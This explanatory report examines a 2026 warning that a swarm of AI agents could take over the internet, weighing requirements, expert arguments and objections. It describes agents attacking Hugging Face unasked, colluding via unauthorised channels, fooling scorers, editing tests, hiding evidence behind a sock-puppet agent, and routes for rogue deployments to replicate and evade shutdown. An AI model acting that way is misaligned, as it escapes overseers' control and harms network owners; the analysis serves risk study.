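# Could a swarm of AI agents take over much of the internet within a year?

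## The warning and what a takeover would require

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Amodei (2026) wrote of his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human input between them. A swarm is many agents running at once that share information and divide work, and a botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by someone else. Security specialists objected to this claim within days, and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the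 internet*, collected several of their objections for the news site Axios. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, one of the specialists quoted, thought the more useful question was "what 'take over' means operationally".

The warning starts from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. Amodei granted that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he argued that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. Amodei also thinks capabilities have been rising much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. That is why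 he gives a timeframe of 6 to 12 months from the date of the essay, which means between March and September 2027.

Amodei's worry is about what a swarm might be able to do. He did not forecast in that sentence that a takeover will happen, and he gave no odds. A capable swarm might never be misaligned, and his proposals aim for that outcome: outside evaluators working inside each leading AI company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. So a 2027 without a takeover would not show that he was wrong. Proof that the best agents of September 2027 still could not take over much of the internet would count against him, but that is hard to prove because nobody can responsibly run the test on the real internet. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose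 AI*, see the same difficulty across the field. They argue that responsible research may never produce realistic evidence of the most dangerous abilities, and that a lack of such evidence does not mean the abilities are absent.

Press coverage lost some of these details. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, opened with the prospect of a swarm seizing computers "within half a year", which is the early end of Amodei's range. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story, put the damage at billions rather than hundreds of billions and explained a botnet as "a network of AI bots linked together with malware". The last error is important because the "bots" in a botnet are the captured devices, which need not contain any AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed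 with Amodei within hours, but in his post, as Franzen quotes it, he endorsed slowing down and independent evaluators without mentioning a botnet.

### The basic terms

A language model is in practice a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it, which is called inference, takes more memory and processing power than most devices have. The weights of one openly available model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, fill about 119 gigabytes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran it on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together rent for five to eight dollars an hour. Smaller related models ran on a single processor. Security cameras and home routers, the kinds of device that have made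 up many ordinary botnets, could not run any of these models.

The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on servers that they or a cloud company control, and customers send requests to those servers. The host can therefore stop the model, which this report calls provider shut-off. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and run them. The owner of a computer can still switch off the copy on it, but other copies keep running.

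The basic method for turning a model into an agent is simple. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 paper by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, describes it. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes its next action, and the program carries it out, for example by running a command or opening a web page. The program then adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for another action. In some of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, the model could also hand part of a task to a new copy of itself, a very small version of a swarm. Developers often test agents inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, but OpenAI's agents got out of one in July.

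A worm is a program that spreads by itself, putting a new copy on each computer it reaches. A botnet is a collection of machines under someone's command. People have built botnets without using worms, and have released worms that took no commands. Automated programs such as search-engine crawlers are also called bots, and by some counts they already produce most web traffic. That is not a takeover, because a crawler only sends requests to machines that other people control.

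### Four senses of "take over"

People who argue about Amodei's sentence often have different events in mind. This report distinguishes four of them, a division that neither Amodei nor his critics use.

The mildest is wide disruption, in which many services stop working at about the same time. Nobody has to control anything for that to happen. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals and government offices around the world. Ortutay recalls it as a glimpse of how vulnerable the internet is and how much it depends on a few providers. Disruption can also be slow. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) describes an imagined future in which self-copying programs, built for useful jobs such as optimising the flow of data, spread through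 the world's computers and clog more and more memory and bandwidth. Joelle Jenny, the former diplomat who wrote it, stressed that no malicious intent would be needed. Even if these programs choked the web, nobody would control it, because nobody would be in charge of the programs.

The next possibility is a very large botnet, in which someone controls a huge number of devices, most of them unimportant, often without their owners noticing. The controller uses them to flood websites with traffic, send spam or steal data, while the rest of the internet keeps working. A familiar example is Mirai, which took over large numbers of cameras and home routers in 2016.

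It is a different matter for someone other than the rightful operators to control a large share of the world's machines, or the key services that everything else depends on, such as the big cloud platforms or the channels through which software companies send out updates. This has never happened. The 2024 outage gives some idea of what control of key services could mean, because it began with one company's legitimate power to change software on machines all over the world at once. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel made a similar point to Sabin, saying that agents could do damage worldwide by breaking into just a handful of software suppliers with many customers.

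The last sense is control that an intruder keeps even after device owners, network operators, software companies and the police have all tried to remove it. No intruder has come close to this on the scale of the internet. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was still turning up on computers more than a decade later, but this was lasting infection rather than lasting control, because its makers had long since stopped using it.

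Stix and colleagues, whose work Uuk and colleagues summarise, make a similar distinction. They grade loss of control over AI by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). An event that scores low on both is a "deviation". Severe loss of control is "bounded" if its persistence is low and "strict" if its persistence is high. The 2024 outage was severe but not persistent, though it involved no AI. A takeover by AI agents would count as strict only if their control survived attempts to remove them.

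Amodei's sentence combines several of these senses. "Botnet" suggests the second, "the entire internet" at least the third, and "persistent" the fourth. The damage figure does not show which he meant, because wide disruption alone might cost hundreds of billions of dollars if it lasted long enough. Taken literally, his sentence describes the most demanding combination, and Dhamani was responding to that reading when she called taking over the entire internet nearly impossible. Madduluri and others who find the danger credible were mostly talking about disruption, so the two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest.

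### What a swarm would need

Researchers have been describing what an AI system would need to operate outside human control since at least 2023, when Kinniment and colleagues at the non-profit evaluator now called METR defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things on its own: bring in money, whether by freelancing or by committing cybercrime; turn that money, or anything else it has, into more computing power; install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The agents of 2023 were far from able to do this, but the definition is still in use. The worry behind it was that once a system can keep thousands or millions of copies running for years, it becomes very hard to put a limit on what it might do.

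That definition describes an AI system that covers its own costs and rents its servers. Taking over the internet would require more, and some of the requirements are different. Combining the published threat models gives six requirements: a reason to do it, the ability to break into many different systems, computing power out of its owner's reach, self-replication, coordination across captured machines, and the ability to survive attempts to remove it.

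Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must have the necessary capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. A harmful propensity can come from people who instruct the system, out of malice or because they think humans should have less control over AI. It can also come from training, because developers may have rewarded a poor stand-in for what they wanted, or the model may have drawn the wrong lesson from good examples. Bengio and colleagues mention an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither instructions nor training directly gives a system the goal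 of taking over the internet, but Uuk and colleagues summarise an argument, known as instrumental convergence, for how other goals could lead to a takeover. According to this argument, an agent that pursues almost any goal hard enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because all of these help with the goal.

There is some evidence of how far current agents behave that way. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This matters for Amodei's word "persistent", because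 an agent that breaks rules to pass a test has a reason to break in somewhere, but less obviously a reason to stay once the test is over. A long or open-ended task might give it one, since the agent can do the task better the longer it runs and the more machines it holds.

Critics of the warning mention the requirement of breaking in most often. The internet runs across disparate networks and technologies, as Dhamani pointed out, so a flaw that gives access to one kind of machine won't work on most others. A swarm could get round some of this variety by going through suppliers whose software runs in many places, as Madduluri noted, but it would then have to defeat organisations that know they are targets. The 2023 definition barely mentions hacking. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, note that Anthropic's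 version was more offensive, asking whether a model could make progress towards accumulating resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving on its own when no human steps in to stop it. That version is much closer to what Amodei later described.

The agents also need somewhere to run, and whoever owns the machines can normally stop them. They could stay on the developer's own servers without anyone noticing. *Frontier Risk Report* calls this a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term comes from an earlier post, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which says the AI itself, an insider at the company or an outside hacker could be responsible. The agents could instead rent servers, as in the 2023 definition, but that takes money and the provider can cancel. They could also capture other people's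 machines, but hardware is a serious obstacle. Air and colleagues observe that only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable processors, although they expect that fraction to grow as capable models get smaller.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs its owner almost nothing to keep going, whereas a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. If the model is commercial, the provider can monitor it and cut it off. If it is open-weight, somebody has to pay for the hardware. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said. The point is strong, but how strong depends on how many machines the agents themselves occupy. A botnet of a million cameras does not need a million copies of the model, because the cameras run ordinary malicious software and only the agents directing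 them need powerful processors. Those agents would still face the limits Lee describes, but there might not be very many of them to pay for.

Self-replication means that a model gets a working copy of itself running on another machine without human help. Air and colleagues divide what must be copied into the weights, the program that turns the model into an agent, and the instructions it works from. They distinguish the ability to replicate from any tendency to do it. If a developer guards a model's weights, the first obstacle is obtaining them, but an agent running on an open-weight model can download them. Kinniment and colleagues left escape from the developer out of their definition because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights.

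Experiments on autonomous replication have moved quickly. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for it "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results, but their review only covers models up to mid-2025. In 2026, Air and colleagues got models to copy themselves onto deliberately vulnerable test servers.

Cooperation among many agents is not a separate item in any of the older lists, which are the four abilities of 2023, the seven capabilities that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, and the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues assess. Bengio and colleagues do, however, count delegating tasks among agentic abilities. All three lists mostly concern a single system, perhaps in many copies. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages that their testers had not authorised. Agents attempting a takeover would also need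 to communicate, but their machines would be scattered across many networks, and defenders would be trying to cut the links or join the conversation.

The last requirement is survival. In 2024 METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Bengio and colleagues describe persistence as the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut a system down, which includes copying itself and taking offensive action against whoever is trying to regain control. Survival also requires the fourth item in the 2023 definition, noticing that a strategy has failed and changing it, because the agents and the people trying to remove them would each adjust to what the other does.

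METR's findings of May 2026 on this requirement were fairly reassuring at the time. Agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were also much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary than at engineering work whose results are easy to check. METR added that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and those months have now passed. The findings also concern companies removing rogue agents from their own servers. On the wider internet, no single owner can order a shutdown, and Air and colleagues argue that once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begun to copy itself, someone has to disable every copy.

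### Which requirements each sense needs

A milder takeover needs much less than all six. The table gives a rough interpretation. No source presents it in this form, and several cells are debatable.

| Requirement | Wide disruption | Very large botnet | Control of a large share of machines or key services | Control that survives removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to do it | No; an accident will do | Yes, from the agents or from people | Yes, from the agents or from people | Yes, and it must outlast the first task |
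| Breaking into many different systems | No; one widely used supplier can be enough | No; a weakness in one common device can be enough | Yes, or else into several key suppliers | Yes, and again whenever defenders close a gap |
| Computing power out of its owner's reach | No | Little, and only while the agents give orders | Yes, for as long as control lasts | Yes |
| Self-replication of the model | No | No | Helpful | Yes, unless people keep supplying new copies |
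| Coordination across captured machines | No | Yes, though simple commands will do | Yes | Yes, with no central point to attack |
| Survival against removal | No | Only until the botnet has done its work | For a time | Yes, by definition |

The table lists few requirements for wide disruption, which explains how people who dismiss the idea of a takeover can still be worried about agents. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". Thousands of agents making tolerable decisions very fast could cause real trouble without controlling much for long. A large botnet requires only slightly more, and people have built many without AI. Agents might add speed and a wider choice of weaknesses to exploit. From the third column on, the requirements start to depend on one another. A swarm that cannot break into many kinds of machine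 will not find enough suitable hardware, and without hardware it cannot replicate beyond its owner's reach. Nobody seems to have modeled how the requirements combine, and Uuk and colleagues list the lack of such a model among the limits of their study.

Air and colleagues distinguish AI worms that humans release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and they see extra barriers for the second kind. A rogue agent built on a leading model would have to obtain or recreate its own weights and then find the hardware to run them. A criminal group or a state can download an open-weight model, pay for servers, choose the targets and restart whatever breaks. The model doesn't need to replicate itself as long as people keep launching new copies. People can therefore supply the motive and much of the computing power, but it is harder for them to supply a way into every kind of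 system.

Hackers who use a swarm of agents also have weaknesses that a misaligned swarm would not have. The police can arrest them, and most of them want something a broken internet would not give them, usually money or information. Sabin reports that in September 2026 researchers at Google and Anthropic described new cases of state-backed and criminal groups using swarms of agents to automate attacks.

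Amodei's warning is about misaligned agents, so it involves the hardest version of the first requirement, that the agents have a reason to take over that nobody gave them. Misalignment and deliberate misuse can overlap, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people could also lose control of AI by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. For example, someone might launch a swarm for an ordinary criminal purpose and then be unable to control it.

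## The case that it could happen within a year

The people who share Amodei's worry do not all have the same event in mind. Some describe a fairly small one that agents could perhaps cause already. Others describe a much larger one, in which AI systems end up with power over governments as well as networks. Amodei's own claim lies between the two, and his argument for it takes up only a few sentences of his essay. Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

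1. In July 2026 a swarm of agents worked together to attack targets that nobody had given them.
2. AI capabilities are rising much faster than they were before the summer, because AI now does part of the work of building its successors.
3. Developers have not fixed the misalignment behind the July attack, so a more capable swarm could be just as misaligned.
4. Much of the internet has weak defences.
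5. Therefore, within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet.

Amodei states the first three premises and implies the fourth, that much of the internet is easy to break into. A swarm could hardly take over the internet otherwise, but the passage containing the warning includes no evidence about defences.

### What the premises support

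The first premise answers a doubt that was reasonable before July, that separate agents would ever organise themselves well enough to attack anything. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and notes that some of them sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. But about 700 agents attacking one company is far less than control of the internet, and the second premise has to show that agents could get from one to the other.

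The third premise is closer to an "if" than to a prediction, since Amodei's plan is meant to make it false. But he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests the problem is widespread. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, described another case to an audience in Toronto. In his account, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence and set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the code was reasonable.

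The evidence for the fourth premise has to come from other people. Ortutay points out that a company like Google could strengthen its defences against AI attackers, but smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment plants can take years to patch their software. Even the AI companies are vulnerable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Sabin cites researchers at the security company Calif, who used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People directed that work, so it is evidence about defences more than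 about what agents would do on their own.

The conclusion depends mainly on the second and fourth premises, because it is a claim about what a swarm could be capable of. The first and third are reasons the capability would be dangerous even if nobody chose to misuse it. If developers solved misalignment, a criminal group or a government might still be able to use an equally capable swarm against the internet, although that would not be the event Amodei described.

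Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify his wording. Slow patching at schools and small businesses would let a swarm build a very large botnet and probably cause wide disruption, but it would not give the swarm control of the big cloud platforms, which have much better defences. None of the premises is about where the agents would run or why nobody could remove them, so the argument doesn't support the word "persistent". Other people have filled some of these gaps.

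### Shared suppliers and hardware nobody can switch off

Rahul Madduluri's point about shared software suppliers helps with the first gap, because customers already trust and run whatever their suppliers send out. His point is the best available answer to the objection that the internet is too varied for anyone to take over. Madduluri told Sabin that persistent swarms "can actually cause many billions in damage today". If he is right, this part of the case doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable. But he was talking about damage, which an attack through a supplier can finish doing in a day. To take control, a swarm would have to keep its access after the supplier noticed.

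Jack Nelson's remark that a swarm need not be perfect gives another reason to think an attack could succeed. One bad decision can make a human break-in fail, but a swarm can still do harm even if most of its agents fail. The argument is strong for disruption, the word Nelson used, but weaker for lasting control, because failed attempts alert defenders and a swarm would have to avoid attention to keep its access.

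Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay how an AI system might keep itself running. A system willing to bend the rules to reach its goals could contact a company that rents out computing power and find a way to run there, on hardware its developer does not control. "So now there's no one to turn you off," Aguirre said, because either the system is paying for the service itself or the people paying don't know it is there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or by getting money, such as Bitcoin.

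Aguirre's route avoids provider shut-off, one of the critics' main reasons for doubt, but the system needs a model it can run elsewhere and hardware good enough to run it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who co-wrote METR and Redwood Research's independent investigation of the July attack, thinks there may be a way round the first requirement. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she told Dwarkesh Patel that agents unable to copy their own weights out of a company might still set up open-weight models elsewhere, with instructions to help the swarm inside. On hardware, Patel asked whether there was really no computing power in the world as poorly secured as Hugging Face's servers. Such hardware may exist, but there has to be enough of it, and it has to stay available once its owners start looking.

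Cotra also offers an explanation for why agents would keep going after their test ended. Each agent in July had a task and a limited budget, which shaped nearly everything it did. Cotra thinks that if the agents had been able to launch new ones, they probably would have, and the new agents could have had the open-ended job of finding ways to help the first group cheat. The new group would have no budget limit and no final answer to submit. Over time, she suggests, it could become a swarm that mainly worked to keep itself going and bring in newer models. Nobody has observed this, but it is more concrete than the general argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources.

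### "AI takeover" is a different and larger claim

Shortly after the investigation came out at the end of August, Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the July attack seemed to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. People have often repeated the line, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who quoted it in his newsletter, *Import AI 471* (2026), less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared.

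Cotra presented the figure as her personal view, a judgement with no calculation behind it. She was measuring from the publicly known "reward hacks" of six months earlier, in which a single agent got a high score in a way its developers had not intended, for example by editing the tests it had to pass. Going from there to more than a thousand agents working together for days seemed to her more than half the distance to a takeover. Her scale is about what agents are inclined to do: how many take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals are, and how much they deceive. The figure is not a probability, and it does not mean that agents have completed half the technical steps. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company.

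The takeover Cotra describes starts inside the company. Hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to catch them and recruit each new model as it arrived. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its work to AI, until the swarm controlled the development of future systems. By then governments and militaries might depend on those systems completely, and the swarm could seize hard power. Cotra expects only the first step soon. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she added that this might already be possible, that much depends on how good a company's security is, and that she lacks the expertise and inside knowledge to settle the question. She said she focuses on deployments inside companies because they seem the most likely to grow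 into a full takeover.

In the same interview, she said one reassuring feature of the incident was that the agents paid almost no attention to humans, but she thinks this was fragile. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check their work, so they put their effort into fooling the scorer. She believes that if they had read that people would check it, they would have tried just as hard to fool people, and would not obviously have needed to be more capable to do so.

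Christiano warned of the same larger event when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge on Earth as humans are today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at roughly even if development goes on as fast as possible. He placed most of that risk in the later part of the period, but also saw meaningful risk in the first 6 to 12 months.

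A week later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano for a figure for the shorter period. He said that over the next year "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within a year at the current pace. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes passages in which his main short-term concern is that AI is increasingly automating AI research.

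AI agents could take over much of the internet without taking over the world, or the reverse. A swarm could hold a huge botnet for months and do enormous damage while governments, armies and courts carried on working. Or AI systems could gain control of a leading AI company, and through it of much else, while websites loaded as usual and nobody's router was infected. The two takeovers could also be stages of one event. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which a swarm gains effective control of its own company and copies itself outside it. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the internet's infrastructure, and later overthrow the US government.

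Christiano's 10% is therefore not the probability of Amodei's botnet. It includes some takeovers that barely involve the internet, and it leaves out internet takeovers that stop short of ruling anyone. It is also the probability that a takeover will happen, while Amodei was writing about what a swarm could do. Christiano's one-in-three figure is more useful here. If he is right, the second premise is true in an extreme form, and such a system might quickly overcome several of the practical obstacles to taking over the internet.

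The three judgements are also not independent, because their agreement partly reflects a shared interpretation of a single event. Sabin thought Amodei had extrapolated from the METR and Redwood findings, which Cotra helped write, and Häggström describes Christiano's scenario as the Hugging Face incident "on steroids".

### Who endorsed a slowdown

Amodei's proposal to slow down has much wider support than his prediction. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman described pacing as a primary topic of recent discussions at OpenAI and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also backed the call (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

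Altman had held this view for some time. In late July, more than six weeks before Amodei wrote about a botnet, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the remark, along with his statement that OpenAI had helped shape the language of a new petition by AI company employees.

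The petition, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July with 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. A few days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request was to prepare ways of coordinating later, not to change pace now. The signatories said that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

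Someone can believe all of that and still think the botnet claim is wrong. They might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks by criminals, biological weapons or the speed of automated research, or because it seems prudent to have a way to slow development before it is needed. Signatures from people who build these systems are good evidence that insiders are worried about the pace. But neither Altman nor the petition addressed whether a swarm could take over the internet by September 2027, so the signatures aren't evidence that one could.

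### The premises that carry most of the weight

The first premise has largely happened, although people dispute what it shows. The third matters less than it seems, since people could supply a motive if the agents had none, and the fourth is already true of many organisations. The deadline therefore depends on the second premise. Within months, agents would have to improve from attacking one company to breaking into many kinds of system or several major suppliers, and do so faster than defenders using the same models could close the gaps. Without that improvement, Madduluri's and Nelson's arguments still support wide disruption, but nothing supports Amodei's date.

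The argument also depends heavily on Aguirre's addition, which is not in Amodei's passage. If agents improved as fast as Christiano fears but could run only on computers whose owners could find them and switch them off, they might still do great damage for a few days. For the botnet to persist, the agents would need enough powerful hardware that nobody could take back from them.

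## The case that it could not, and the view in between

Many who doubt Amodei's warning also begin their argument with hardware. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies how to control AI models' behavior, told Ortutay that a takeover was unlikely anytime soon. He said the smartest current models need "massive data centers just to run them", and very few places in the world could host one. He could imagine things getting out of hand if a model could replicate on other people's systems, because operators would shut it down in one place and it would reappear in Russia, where they could not reach it. But he wanted at least theoretical evidence that a model could do this.

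Thickstun's argument and a related one from Rob T. Lee are stronger together. Lee describes a "leash": the agents must either depend on a provider who can cut them off or pay for hardware. A swarm could try to avoid both by running on captured machines at the owners' expense, as ordinary botnets do. If Thickstun is right, that won't work, because almost none of the machines it might capture could run a good enough model.

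Providers' safeguards hinder attackers but don't always stop them. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen hackers switch to openly available models after running into the safeguards on Claude.

The cost is harder to judge. The two processors on which Air and colleagues ran their largest model together rent for five to eight dollars an hour, so a thousand copies running nonstop would cost roughly $120,000 to $190,000 a day. (One copy can serve several agents at once, so a thousand agents would cost less.) That would deter a small gang but not a government. Break-ins cost money too. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), written by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, estimates how much from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute set Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, against a deliberately vulnerable, undefended simulation of a company network. The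 model captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which works out at about $8,000 to $42,000 per success. MalwareTech argues that a criminal could hire several people for that price. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the success rate in that test was still rising as the model's budget grew.

Cost also restrains only attackers who have to pay, and a misaligned swarm might not have to. OpenAI, for example, was paying for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

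Thickstun's objection is partly out of date. Data centres are so large mainly because many customers use a model at once, and a single copy needs much less hardware. The evidence he asked for also already existed, since Pan, Dai and colleagues had reported self-replication in 2025. Three weeks after his remarks appeared, Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). They concluded that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. For now, these models make mistakes when they have to put all the steps together, and their numbers might take days to double. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to a Reuters story in Geo News,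 *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

The sceptics have a strong case about the strongest models of autumn 2026, which are too big to run on most of the machines a swarm could capture. The main question is whether a model can soon be small enough for those machines and still good enough to plan attacks. Thickstun was describing current models, while Amodei was writing about the models of March to September 2027.

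### Many networks, and people who fight back

Smaller models would not remove Numa Dhamani's objection that the internet's variety makes a single takeover hard to picture. An ordinary worm repeats one attack on every machine that has the same weakness, and it stops spreading when it runs out of such machines. To keep going, a swarm would have to find a new attack for each kind of system, and each search would take computing power.

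AI agents might be better at this than ordinary worms. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Reuters he was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. The shared suppliers Rahul Madduluri pointed to also give a swarm a way around some of the variety. Dhamani's argument is therefore very strong against a swarm controlling "the entire internet", as Amodei put it, but weaker against one controlling a large share of it.

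Defenders would also respond. MalwareTech points out that an intruder who gets in through a previously unknown flaw is still on someone else's network, and has to take further steps there that defenders can detect. This counts most against persistence, because a swarm that stays for months gives defenders months to notice it. But MalwareTech also says that attackers were already winning before AI, often because organisations react too slowly to the alarms they receive. A slow reaction may still be enough against an intruder who plans to stay for a year, but it is much less use against one who needs only an hour, so wide disruption remains plausible.

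MalwareTech's main argument is that AI adds less than people think. Attacks that spread by themselves are decades old, and criminals can buy most of what they need as a ready-made service. Language models are also very slow compared with ordinary code. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". The article came out in early September, before Amodei's essay, and was aimed at the marketing of security products. It gives good reasons why criminals might not bother with agents. Those reasons apply less to misaligned agents, which would not be choosing between AI and a cheaper tool, although they too would probably use ordinary programs for fast, repetitive work.

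### The missing steps

Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that a malicious swarm was "far-fetched". He said anyone can produce endless "science-fiction plots" if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which leaves several of the necessary steps unexplained. Dhamani's complaint that "take over" has no operational meaning is similar, because a claim that vague is very hard to test.

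Amodei could reply that a full account would help attackers. That excuses only some of the gaps, because researchers can test one step in a closed setting and publish the success rate without the instructions. Zhou and Freeman did roughly this for replication, but nobody has done it for the whole chain of steps.

Amodei does offer the July attack as evidence. Sabin notes that it happened in a hacking test before release, for which OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous behaviour. Some researchers blame the whole episode on negligence. A product with its safeguards on might well behave better. But Amodei's worry extends beyond finished products, and a company's unreleased models are the most likely to run with fewer safeguards.

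Notch's criticism is a reason not to accept the warning yet, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. The sceptics also leave out steps in their argument, because they say "far-fetched" and "nearly impossible" without estimating what would stop a swarm, or when. Nobody has ever taken over the internet, which supports the sceptics' view but doesn't prove it, since until July nobody had seen hundreds of AI agents join an attack that no one had ordered.

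### The argument from company interest

Other critics question the motives of those giving the warning. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Trent (2026) describes a loop in which Anthropic releases the most capable model it can, publishes reports about how dangerous such models are, and then demands rules and audits that only a handful of companies can afford. He writes that a $100 million training run is a trivial expense for Anthropic but would put a start-up out of business. He also thinks fear helps Anthropic grow as it heads for a stock market listing, because a product that might end civilisation sounds very powerful. Trent cites better-known people who share his suspicion, including David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens governments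 into writing rules that suit it.

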